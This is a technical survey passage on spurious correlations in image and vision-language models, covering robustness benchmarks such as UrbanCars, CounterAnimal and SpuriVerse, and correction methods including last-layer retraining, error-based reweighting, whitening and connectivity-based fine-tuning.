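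Larger models are often trained on more data and use smaller patches, so these correlations combine several effects. Sarridis and colleagues therefore also compared models that differed in only one property. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Change | Comparisons | ImageNet | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger vision transformer | 26 | +2.6 | −0.6 | −4.2 |
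| Patches of 32 pixels instead of 16 | 7 | −3.8 | +1.6 | −6.8 |
| Higher image resolution | 25 | +1.7 | −0.3 | +3.4 |

The average 4.2-point drop in UrbanCars accuracy with model size comes from two related families, SigLIP and SigLIP2. Accuracy fell by an average of 15 points in the nine comparisons involving these families and rose by an average of 1.5 points in the other 17. Overall, it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. The study therefore shows that larger models aren't reliably more robust, but it doesn't show that size is harmful in general.

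Model size correlated more strongly with accuracy when fewer cues were misleading. The correlation was 0.52 when both the background and the extra object matched the car, 0.49 when only the background was wrong, 0.25 when only the extra object was wrong, and 0.16 when both were wrong. The correlation between the amount of data and accuracy stayed between 0.50 and 0.61.

### Whether better data explains the difference

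Sarridis and colleagues conclude that data size and curation predict robustness better than model size does. Their main evidence for curation is a 25-point gap on UrbanCars between models pretrained on two datasets of similar size, DFNDR-2B and the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B. The table gives average scores for these and other datasets.

| Training data | Selection | ImageNet | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
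|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | Learned filter and reinforcement | 78.4% | 78.0% | 78.7% |
| DFN-2B | Learned filter | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| LAION-2B | Loose filter | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | Unfiltered | 75.0% | 77.7% | 54.1% |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | Curated | 77.4% | 84.2% | 49.7% |
| DataComp-1B | Filtered | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | Unfiltered | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |

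Models pretrained on DFN-2B, which uses a learned filter without the reinforcement step, scored about the same on UrbanCars as those pretrained on the loosely filtered LAION-2B. Filtering alone therefore probably doesn't explain DFNDR-2B's lead. DFNDR-2B was also developed for MobileCLIP2, the model family with the highest UrbanCars average (80.1%), so model design may have contributed.

DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B allow a closer comparison because DataComp is filtered from the same source. Models pretrained on DataComp had much higher average scores on ImageNet and CelebA, but the two datasets tied on UrbanCars. These averages still cover different sets of models. Sarridis and colleagues also compared datasets within seven groups of similar models. Curated and larger datasets tended to do better, although the results varied with the architecture.

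The benefit of more data may also level off on some benchmarks. In the unfiltered CommonPool series, the UrbanCars average rose from 21.2% with 13 million examples to 40.7% with 128 million and 62.0% with 1 billion, but was 60.8% with 12.8 billion. The CelebA average, by contrast, rose from 52.7% to 82.1% between the two largest datasets. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model trained on 10 billion examples will resist a particular cue better than one trained on 1 billion.

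The type of encoder doesn't explain the results well either. On UrbanCars, the ConvNeXt models averaged 61.9%, the standard CLIP transformers 53.3% and the ResNets 50.8%. But results varied widely within each family, and the models were trained on different data.

Data size predicts performance better than model size does on UrbanCars, but only slightly better on CelebA. The evidence for data curation is mixed. Zero-shot scores also depend on the wording of the captions. With a broader set of captions, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose from 0.05 to 0.19.

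### The dispute over CLIP's robustness

CLIP became known for its robustness because it did well on altered versions of ImageNet. The presence of similar images in its huge training set doesn't fully explain this. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed the training images that were more similar to the test sets than ImageNet's own training images were. Models trained on the remaining images still generalised far better than ImageNet models of similar accuracy.

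Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* that the older tests might miss cues CLIP learned from web data, because those tests targeted the weaknesses of ImageNet models. They collected animal photographs from iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds, and used one CLIP model to find classes on which its accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points between backgrounds. The resulting test set, CounterAnimal, has 45 classes, with 7,174 photographs on easy backgrounds and 5,926 on hard ones. The same CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass.

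| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | CLIP, DFN-2B | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | CLIP, DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | CLIP, LAION-2B | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 |
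| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet labels | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Two of the ViT-B/16 models were equally accurate on the easy images, but the CLIP version's accuracy fell 4.4 points more on the hard ones. The comparison is biased against CLIP, because Wang and colleagues chose images that were difficult for a CLIP model. It still shows that CLIP's advantage on the older tests doesn't extend to every cue.

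Larger CLIP models generally had smaller accuracy drops on CounterAnimal, which varies only the background. Model size also predicted accuracy fairly well in UrbanCars when only the background was misleading, so the results on the two datasets may not conflict.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether CLIP's training objective protects against spurious cues. They fine-tuned CLIP models on nine classes of object, each shown against a particular background colour in 80% of its images. Training the models to match images to captions gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary classification training when the colours changed. The particular captions used in training may therefore matter more than the objective.

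In *Concept Regions Matter*, Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) later questioned how much of the CounterAnimal drop comes from the background. They grouped similar patches of each image into regions and blocked the model's attention to one region at a time. They counted a region as important if blocking it made the image much less similar to the caption, then checked whether the important regions overlapped more with the animal or the background.

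A CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy images and 46.6% of the hard ones. The method attributed 6.2% of the errors on easy images and 7.3% of those on hard images to the background. By this measure, the background accounts for about 1.4 points of the 14.5-point gap in error rate. Most errors were confusions between similar animals, such as jaguars and cheetahs.

This may underestimate the influence of the background, which could change a close decision between two cats even if the model relies mostly on the animal. But *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method, which is meant to isolate the object. With this method, the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two CLIP models hardly changed, so the background can't be the only cause.

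Agarwal and colleagues also made COVAR, a test set that places objects from 33 ImageNet classes on 20 types of background and varies their size and viewpoint. Shrinking the object roughly doubled the share of errors that came from the background. In models trained on DataComp-1B, this share was 30.5% with 16-pixel patches and 50.7% with 32-pixel patches. Curating the training data had a smaller effect. For ViT-L/14 on new backgrounds at normal size, the share was 15.7% with two curated datasets and 16.9% with LAION-2B.

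CLIP's robustness also depends on the cue and on how people use the model. *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) reports that CLIP's advantage fell considerably when researchers fitted a new linear layer to the frozen encoder using ImageNet labels. *From What to How* (2025) found that zero-shot CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than linear classifiers did, but did much worse with ambiguous class names, such as "crane", and with text in images. On the Waterbirds dataset, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly classified 88.3% of waterbirds shown on water and 70.1% of those shown on land.

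### SpuriVerse and the cost of unlearning shortcuts

Waterbirds and UrbanCars test cues that researchers chose in advance. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, instead started from mistakes that a model had already made:

1. They collected 11,225 questions about images that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, out of 55,911.
2. GPT-4o identified 1,717 errors that might come from a spurious cue, and people confirmed 194 of them.
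3. For each one, an image generator made ten images with the suspected cue and ten without it. The correct answer was the same for all 20.
4. They kept the question if the cue lowered the accuracy of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Qwen-VL-Max by at least 30 points.

This left 124 patterns, each with one original image and ten synthetic images that contain the cue. In one example, a person walks with ski poles and the model answers that they are skiing.

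Yang and colleagues tested 15 large vision-language models, all now superseded. The best accuracy on the original images was 37.9%, below the 40.7% expected from guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64% and 85%. GPT-4o scored 15.3% because the questions were selected for its wrong answers, but the other models' low scores suggest they share many of its shortcuts.

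Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the original images from 16.1% to 25.0%. Asking it to first identify possible spurious features raised accuracy to 41.9%.

Fine-tuning helped much more. The table shows accuracy for two smaller models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on original images with cues that weren't in the fine-tuning data, and on ordinary questions.

| Fine-tuning data | Llama: new cues | Llama: ordinary | Qwen: new cues | Qwen: ordinary |
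|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6% | 73.4% | 35.2% | 81.2% |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8% | 71.2% | 34.4% | 79.8% |
| Original images with cues | 59.2% | 66.5% | 45.6% | 81.4% |
| Synthetic images with cues | 80.0% | 56.8% | 78.4% | 67.2% |
| Synthetic images and ordinary questions | 71.2% | 64.7% | 64.8% | 74.5% |

Synthetic examples roughly doubled accuracy on new cues but lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 17 points for Llama and 14 points for Qwen. Adding ordinary questions to the mix recovered about half of that loss but reduced the gain on new cues somewhat.

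Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned to pay attention to the whole scene, and that they had depended on shortcuts for some of their accuracy on ordinary questions. The models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is wrong in every SpuriVerse question but often right elsewhere. The test set of new cues also has only about 25 original images.

### Traces of the camera and image processing

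Pretrained image encoders can pick up cues that are invisible to people. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 encoders for information about JPEG compression, sharpening, resizing and the camera. For many of the vision-language encoders, a linear probe could identify which of six JPEG compression levels had been used more than 80% of the time. Even with 95% of each image masked, a probe could identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time for every vision-language encoder, compared with 11% by chance.

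Ramos and colleagues measured the harm from these traces by photographing 730 objects and scenes with both a smartphone and an older digital camera, then using each photograph to search for its counterpart. Every encoder did worse when the wrong images came from the same type of camera as the query. For one encoder, the share of correct first results fell from nearly 100% to below 85%.

Vision-language encoders were the most sensitive to image processing overall, followed by some supervised models, especially ConvNeXts. Self-supervised encoders, which learn from images without labels or captions, were the least affected. One likely reason is that their training changes colours and blurs images heavily, which removes many traces of processing. Ramos and colleagues found that adding such changes to a vision-language model's training also reduced these traces.

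*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) traces models' reliance on camera settings to their pretraining data. In a large set of web images, for example, photographs with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than those with captions about plots of land. The researchers trained models on three subsets of this data, each with 6.4 million images, and varied how strongly the camera settings correlated with the subject. The stronger the correlation, the more the camera settings interfered with recognition.

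They also made existing encoders less sensitive to JPEG settings by adding a linear layer trained to hide them. The layer reduced sensitivity to other traces too, including those left by the camera, and maintained or slightly improved ordinary recognition performance. It often improved accuracy on unusual images, especially for the most sensitive encoders, but sometimes lowered it for less sensitive ones such as DINOv2.

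### Pretrained cues that survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't necessarily remove a cue that the task data lacks. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a linear classifier. For an input $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\ell_w(x_i,y_i)=\big(\sigma(w^\top x_i)-y_i\big)\,x_i,$$

where $w$ is the list of weights and $\sigma$ turns the classifier's output into a probability. Each update is a multiple of an input, so fine-tuning can change the weights only in directions that occur in the task data. If pretraining gave a large weight to a yellow square and no task image contains anything like one, that weight stays the same.

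Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog images in ImageNet, pretrained a ResNet-18 on the result, and fine-tuned it on several datasets without squares. Adding the square to test images then caused more errors in this model than in one pretrained on the original images. The effect was strongest when they retrained only the last layer, but it remained when they updated every layer.

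They then added squares at random to all classes in the fine-tuning data, so that the square no longer predicted the class. This removed the bias when they updated the whole network, but only partly when they trained just the last layer.

Natural cues transferred as well. An ordinary ImageNet model associates yellow circles with tennis balls and chain-like patterns with fences. After the model was fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, which has neither class, adding these patterns to the images still shifted its predictions. A model trained on CIFAR-10 from scratch didn't have this problem. In another experiment, a model pretrained on faces had learned to associate men with old age, and it kept this association after its last layer was retrained on equal numbers of young and old men and women.

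A balanced task dataset therefore can't guarantee an unbiased model, particularly if the pretrained network stays frozen.

### Choosing a pretrained model

If the cue is known, the best way to choose a model is to test each candidate on a small set of examples that contains every combination of cue and label. Each candidate should be tested as it will be used, either with the final captions or after fine-tuning. Choosing by model family is not a safe substitute, since two versions of the same SigLIP2 model with different image resolutions scored 48.8% and 64.0% on UrbanCars.

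The type of cue can narrow down which fixes to try. If the cue is the background, smaller patches and higher resolution are worth trying, especially when the object is small. If the cue comes from the camera or from image processing, a self-supervised encoder such as DINOv2 is a good candidate, and processing all images the same way removes some of the differences. If the task data has almost no counterexamples, collecting them will probably help more than changing the pretrained model. If the cue comes from pretraining, the fine-tuning data should include it equally often with every label, and updating the whole network is safer than training only the last layer.

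If the cue is unknown, it makes sense to compare models with different kinds of pretraining on data from a new source, such as another hospital or camera. A large drop in accuracy is a reason to examine the errors, guess which feature caused them, and test pairs of images with and without that feature, as Yang and colleagues did.

Agreement between models does not rule out a shortcut. *Spuriosity Rankings* compared 89 models and found that spurious cues often caused large accuracy gaps on the same classes, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models. If one model fails on a class shown outside its usual setting, that class is a good place to start testing the others.

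## Correcting a model by retraining it

There are two main ways to retrain a classifier that relies on a spurious cue. Last-layer retraining replaces only the final linear layer, which takes minutes and often only a few hundred labelled images. Fine-tuning continues to train the whole network, so it can also change the features, but it takes more compute and can leave the cue's influence intact.

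### Last-layer retraining step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues call their version of last-layer retraining deep feature reweighting (DFR). It works as follows:

1. Train the network in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the network and discard its final layer.
3. Collect held-out examples, which the network didn't see in training, and label each one with its class and the value of the cue. Keep every example from the smallest group and equally many, chosen at random, from each of the others.
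4. Run these examples through the frozen network and store the representation $z_i$ of each.
5. Fit a new linear layer to the representations by logistic regression. Repeat this ten times with different random samples and average the weights.
6. Measure worst-group accuracy on separate test data.

For two classes, with labels $y_i$ of −1 and +1, the logistic regression minimises

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log\!\big(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top z_i+b)}\big)+\lambda\sum_j|w_j|,$$

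where $m$ is the number of examples, $w$ and $b$ are the weights and offset of the new layer, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty makes many of the weights exactly zero, which helps because there are few examples. The usual Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land, so each fit uses 4 × 133 = 532 images to set 2,048 weights in a ResNet-50. The only setting to tune is $\lambda$.

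Reusing the training data in step 3 works less well, probably because the network has memorised the exceptions in that data, so their representations are easier to classify than those of new exceptions.

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 on the two image datasets and BERT on the two text datasets. Group DRO, unlike last-layer retraining, needs a group label for every training example.

| Dataset | Standard: worst group | Standard: average | New last layer: worst group | New last layer: average | Group DRO: worst group |
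|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 98.1% | 92.9% | 94.2% | 91.4% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 95.3% | 88.3% | 91.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 82.8% | 74.7% | 82.1% | 77.7% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 92.1% | 70.1% | 87.2% | 69.9% |

Last-layer retraining roughly matched group DRO on three of the datasets while using far fewer group labels. It had the advantage of training on the validation data, which group DRO used only to choose settings. Average accuracy fell by 1 to 5 points. Some loss is expected, because the cue gives the right answer for most of the examples in this average.

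### Why a new last layer is often enough

Last-layer retraining can work only if the network already represents the core feature. One ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds did represent it, since its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when the backgrounds were removed from the images.

Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the network's score for an image is close to a simple sum:

$$s(\text{bird on background})\approx s(\text{bird})+s(\text{background}).$$

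Suppose a positive score means "waterbird", and a gull contributes +2 while the forest background contributes −3. The total is −1, so the network answers "landbird". If a new final layer halves the influence of the background, the total becomes 2 − 1.5 = +0.5 and the answer is correct, even though the network's representation of the gull hasn't changed.

Izmailov and colleagues tested whether training methods designed for robustness produce better features or only a better final layer. On Waterbirds, a ResNet-50 had a worst-group accuracy of 68.8% with standard training and 90.6% with group DRO. After they retrained each model's final layer on balanced data, the standard model scored 91.1% and the group DRO model 90.0%. On all six datasets they tried, robust training improved the result after retraining by at most 1 or 2 points, so group DRO's advantage came mostly from its final layer.

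Reweighting existing features has limits, however. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet ResNet-50 on images repainted with misleading textures. Its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81.4% for a ResNet-50 trained entirely on such images. The retrained model's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. When the last layer was retrained on a mixture of ordinary and repainted images, accuracy fell only to 74.5%, and shape bias still reached 30.6%. Results for a ViT-B/16 were similar.

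### How the base model affects the result

Izmailov and colleagues applied last-layer retraining to their 78 Waterbirds models, to another 78 on CelebA, and to 40 each on satellite images and chest X-rays.

Before retraining, many of the Waterbirds models had a worst-group accuracy of about 20%, and worst-group accuracy had little relation to average accuracy. After retraining, worst-group accuracy rose linearly with the original average accuracy on every dataset except the X-rays. This held for both CNNs and transformers, so a model's original average accuracy predicted its corrected performance better than its architecture did.

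The model with the highest worst-group accuracy before correction is not always the best one to retrain. On CelebA, the ResNet-101 had the highest accuracy before correction (51%), but a ConvNeXt Large had the highest after it (92.2%).

The X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the spurious cue was a chest drain, which is used to treat the condition. Retraining often brought little improvement. Izmailov and colleagues suggest that the original final layers already weighted the features well, which would leave nothing for retraining to correct.

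The highest score on Waterbirds was 97.2%, from the ConvNeXt Large that had reached 88.9% with standard fine-tuning. A second version, pretrained only on the full ImageNet collection, reached 94.0% with only its new final layer trained on Waterbirds. Fine-tuning the network first raised this to just 94.3%.

Since that collection includes many of the Waterbirds species, these scores are weak evidence of resistance to a spurious cue. Even a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet-1k reached 88.2% without fine-tuning on Waterbirds and 92.9% with it. Fine-tuning helped more consistently on the other three datasets, where every model improved.

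Izmailov and colleagues isolated the effect of pretraining by starting a ResNet-50 from five sets of weights. One set was random, and the other four were pretrained on ImageNet-1k, one with labels and three with self-supervised methods (DINO, SimCLR and Barlow Twins). After last-layer retraining, the randomly initialised network did much worse than the pretrained ones on Waterbirds and the satellite images, and somewhat worse on CelebA. Pretraining with labels gave the best results, but the self-supervised methods were close. Pretraining the network therefore mattered more than the choice among these methods.

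The training settings that work best before correction may not work best after it. On CelebA, a ResNet-50 trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) had the lowest worst-group accuracy of all the settings tried, but the highest after last-layer retraining. Augmentation can also damage the features that retraining relies on. Blending pairs of satellite images during the initial training lowered the post-retraining score from 42% to 30%, possibly because it obscured fine detail.

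### Correcting a model that relies heavily on the cue

Le and colleagues retrained the last layers of a ResNet-18 and a ViT-B/16 on Waterbirds and on the ISIC skin-lesion photographs, where the cue is a coloured patch. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Model | ISIC: before | ISIC: after | Waterbirds: before | Waterbirds: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 37% | 71% | 46% | 82% |
| ViT-B/16 | 16% | 76% | 66% | 86% |

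On ISIC, the transformer had by far the lower score before retraining and a slightly higher one afterwards. So although it appeared to rely most on the patches, it was no harder to correct.

This is possible because retraining discards the original final layer. The score before retraining depends on how that layer weighted the patch and the lesion, whereas the new score depends on how well a linear classifier can separate benign from malignant lesions using the frozen representation.

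A map of the transformer's representations supports this explanation. Images with the same cue value lay close together even when their classes differed, so the cue shaped the representation more than the class did. A linear classifier can still separate the classes if they differ along one direction, even if the representations vary much more along others.

The 5-point difference after retraining is too small to show that transformers are easier to correct. The comparison covers only one model of each type, and the way the last layer was retrained made a larger difference. When Le and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-18's existing last layer on balanced ISIC data instead of fitting a new one with DFR, its worst-group accuracy reached only 51%. However, DFR lowered average accuracy from 85% to 79%.

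### The cue stays in the representation

One objection to last-layer retraining is that it leaves the spurious information in the network. Le and colleagues measured how strongly the neurons feeding the final layer responded to the part of the image containing the cue. Retraining set between 37% and 89% of the final layer's weights to zero, but the average response among the neurons still in use was nearly the same as before. Retraining had produced a better combination of neurons without selectively removing those that respond to the cue.

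A cue that is still available in the representation may not matter for a classifier with a fixed task. It matters more if someone later trains another classifier on the same representation. It also matters if a neuron responds to both the lesion and the patch, because the final layer can't use the neuron's response to the lesion without also using its response to the patch.

### A harder case in medical images

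In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) had earlier tested the method with a ResNet-50 on ISIC photographs. No malignant image in the archive had a patch, so they pasted patches into 60 malignant validation images and 479 malignant test images.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
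| Benign, patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Average | 90.1% | 87.4% |

The classifier missed far fewer cancers after retraining, but it misclassified 22% of benign lesions without a patch as malignant, up from 6%.

Less reliance on patches can't explain most of the improvement, because the network detected cancers equally well with and without a patch before retraining. A more likely cause is the change in class balance. Malignant images made up 12% of the original training set but half of the retraining set, so the new layer would be more likely to classify an image as malignant. This would raise accuracy on both malignant groups and lower it on both benign groups, as happened here.

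After retraining, the classifier was more accurate on images with a patch than on those without one, by 13 points for malignant lesions and 18 for benign ones. A classifier that ignored patches would not show this pattern unless the images also differed in difficulty. The balanced data may have introduced a new cue. All the patches on malignant lesions were pasted in, while those on benign lesions were genuine, so any visible trace of the editing would reveal the class. The test images had the same flaw, so testing on them couldn't reveal the problem. Pasting patches into some benign images as well would be one way to check.

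### Group balance explains most of the benefit

Some researchers found that last-layer retraining helped even when the held-out data seemed as unbalanced as the training data. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) first suspected that two properties of training explained this result.

The first is neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class shrink towards a single point. The large groups would largely determine where that point lies, which would bias the final layer. The second is the tendency of logistic regression to approach the classifier with the widest margin between the classes. That classifier might be more robust when fitted to new data.

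The evidence supported neither explanation. The representations did not collapse even after more than three times the usual amount of training. The retrained layer was still far from the widest-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps, and margins on the held-out data predicted each group's accuracy poorly.

Hill and colleagues then varied the ratio of small to large groups from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training data and the held-out data. They kept the amount of data constant and gave the standard model the held-out examples as extra training data, so both methods used the same number of examples. Retraining clearly beat standard training only when the held-out data was better balanced across groups than the training data, and it did harm when the held-out data was less balanced.

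Hill and colleagues repeated the experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a transformer about the size of a ResNet-50, and got matching results, so the quality of the held-out data matters for both architectures. This finding explains part of the puzzle about unbalanced data, because the standard Waterbirds validation set is much better balanced than the training set. It doesn't explain why standard training produces usable core features, which they leave as an open question.

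### Finding the rare groups without labels

If group balance is the main ingredient, a method without group labels needs another way to give rare examples more weight. Automatic feature reweighting (AFR), one of the methods that Hill and colleagues examined, uses the original model's errors. It gives held-out example $i$ a weight proportional to

$$\frac{1}{n_{y_i}}\,e^{-\gamma\hat p_i},$$

where $n_{y_i}$ is the number of held-out examples in its class, $\hat p_i$ is the probability that the original model gave the correct label, and $\gamma$ controls the strength of the effect. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 for a waterbird on water and 0.10 for a waterbird on land. With $\gamma=4$, the second image gets $e^{4\times0.85}\approx30$ times the weight of the first.

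This approach works if the model's errors come mainly from the cue. Mislabelled and blurred images also get high weights, so the highest-weighted examples are worth inspecting.

A fully trained network may classify even the exceptions in its training data correctly, so its errors there are less useful for finding them. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) proposes changing each training image slightly and checking whether the prediction flips. Predictions for examples that follow the cue are stable because they depend on a shared rule, while the network fits the exceptions using details that are easier to disrupt. Rebalancing the training data with the examples found this way raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%. Using true group labels raised it to 85.8%, so the method achieved about four-fifths of that gain.

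### Whitening the representation

Another approach changes the representation's scale instead of the balance of the data. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the fact that a linear classifier with a penalty on squared weights favours directions in which the representation varies a lot. If direction $k$ has variance $\lambda_k$, and $v_k$ is the direction's influence on the output after adjusting for scale, the penalty is

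$$\|w\|^2=\sum_k\frac{v_k^2}{\lambda_k}.$$

If the background direction has a variance of 25 and the bird direction has a variance of 1, the penalty for the same influence is 25 times smaller through the background direction than through the bird direction. Whitening centres the representation, removes the correlations between its directions and rescales each direction to a variance of 1, so the penalty is no longer smaller for the background.

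Whitening doesn't remove every reason to use the cue. Holstege and colleagues derive the limiting weights for artificial data in which a core feature always has the label as its mean and a cue agrees with the label 90% of the time. Both have noise with variance $\sigma^2$, and there are more irrelevant inputs than examples. After whitening, the weights on the two features, measured on a common scale, approach

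$$w_{\text{core}}=\frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},\qquad w_{\text{cue}}=\frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho=0.8$ is the correlation between the cue and the label.

| Noise variance | Weight on core feature | Weight on cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The classifier almost ignores the cue when the core feature has little noise, however much the cue is amplified. When the core feature is noisy, the cue still provides useful evidence about the label, so the classifier uses it.

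Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on representations from four fine-tuned encoders, using class labels but no group labels to fit the new layer:

| Encoder | Dataset | Effect of whitening on worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Waterbirds | 13.5 points higher |
| ResNet-50 | CelebA | Significantly higher |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | Waterbirds and CelebA | Similar to ResNet-50 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | No significant change |
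| DeBERTa-v3 | MultiNLI | Similar to BERT |

The result depended more on the task than on the choice between a CNN and a transformer. A simpler procedure, scaling each number in the representation separately, worked much worse than whitening for the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds but about as well for the DINO transformer on CelebA.

Whitening is based on the assumption that the spurious cue lies in high-variance directions. On MultiNLI, whitening made the classifier use lower-variance directions, but worst-group accuracy hardly changed. The spurious cue in this dataset is negation, which may not be a high-variance feature and can be necessary for understanding the sentence.

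Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets. This benefit may depend on having so little balanced data. Holstege and colleagues used a Waterbirds validation set with only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample contained 52 images instead of the usual 532.

### Why fine-tuning the whole network can leave the cue in place

Fine-tuning can change every feature in the network, but whether it changes how the network classifies depends partly on how far the weights move.

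Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, study this by looking at the networks between two trained models. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the models' weights, the straight path between them is

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_1+t\,\theta_2,\qquad 0\le t\le1.$$

Two models are linearly connected if the loss along the straight path between their weights never exceeds a linear interpolation of the losses at the two ends. Any excess is called a barrier. Lubana and colleagues call two models mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their performance unaffected. For example, a model that ignores backgrounds is not mechanistically similar to one that relies on them.

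They conjecture that if a barrier remains between two models however their units are reordered, the models are mechanistically dissimilar. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and support it with experiments on larger CNNs. The conjecture doesn't imply the reverse, so two connected models could still rely on different cues.

In one set of experiments, ResNet-18 and VGG-13 networks were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs with a small square whose position indicated the class, then fine-tuned on photographs without squares. With a small or medium learning rate, the new weights usually stayed linearly connected to the old ones, and the network still used the square to predict the class when it reappeared. A large learning rate produced a loss barrier between the old and new weights, and the square no longer affected the network's predictions. But large updates can also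 destroy useful features from pretraining.

A further test used only 2,500 photographs without squares to correct a ResNet-18. The square had appeared in 60% of the network's original training images. In the last column of the table, the object in the photograph is replaced but the square stays the same, so a high score means the network classifies the photograph by the square.

| Correction | No square | Square matches object | Square in random position | Square kept, object replaced |
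|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 75.8% | 98.7% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.8% |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the network looked healthy on images without squares. Its accuracy collapsed when the squares returned in random positions.

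The poor result for last-layer retraining is consistent with its success on Waterbirds, because the correction data were different. Group-balanced data include the cue with every label, so a classifier that relies on the cue makes errors that training can reduce. It makes no such errors on data without the cue. Salman and colleagues found the same problem with yellow squares.

The last method in the table, connectivity-based fine-tuning, deliberately moves the network across a barrier. It minimises the sum of three losses:

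- The usual classification loss on images without the cue.
- A barrier loss, which pushes the loss on the original data towards a fixed high value at random points between the old and new weights.
- An invariance loss, which brings the average representation of each class with the cue closer to its average without the cue.

The barrier loss moves the network away from its old solution, and the invariance loss moves it towards one that ignores the cue. This worked well on CIFAR-10 but less well on CIFAR-100. When 90% of the original CIFAR-100 images had a cue, the corrected network scored 28.5% without the cue and 72.9% with it, so it still relied heavily on the cue. The method also needs the original data and a set of images without the cue. Lubana and colleagues tested it only on artificial cues and CNNs, so it is unclear how well it would work on transformers or natural backgrounds.

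### Later training can undo a correction

Later fine-tuning can also remove a network's resistance to a cue. In the June 2026 experiment with textured CIFAR-10 photographs described above, one epoch of training in which texture was highly predictive of the class removed most of the benefit of earlier training in which texture was uninformative.

A model can come to rely on the cue again even if the network stays frozen and only the classifier is refitted. New linear classifiers fitted to frozen representations of the textured photographs had 56.9% accuracy on images with conflicting cues when texture was unreliable in the fitting data, but 11.4% when it was highly predictive. The share of answers that followed texture was 4.9% with unreliable texture and 85.5% with highly predictive texture. The same pattern appeared at all four texture strengths tested.

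Later fine-tuning can undo a correction in the same way that last-layer retraining makes one. The representation contains both cues, and the balance of the new data determines which one the classifier uses. Every later round of training therefore has to keep the data balanced or weight the rare groups more heavily. Testing the model only before its final fine-tuning could miss the return of the shortcut.

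### How to recognise a failed correction

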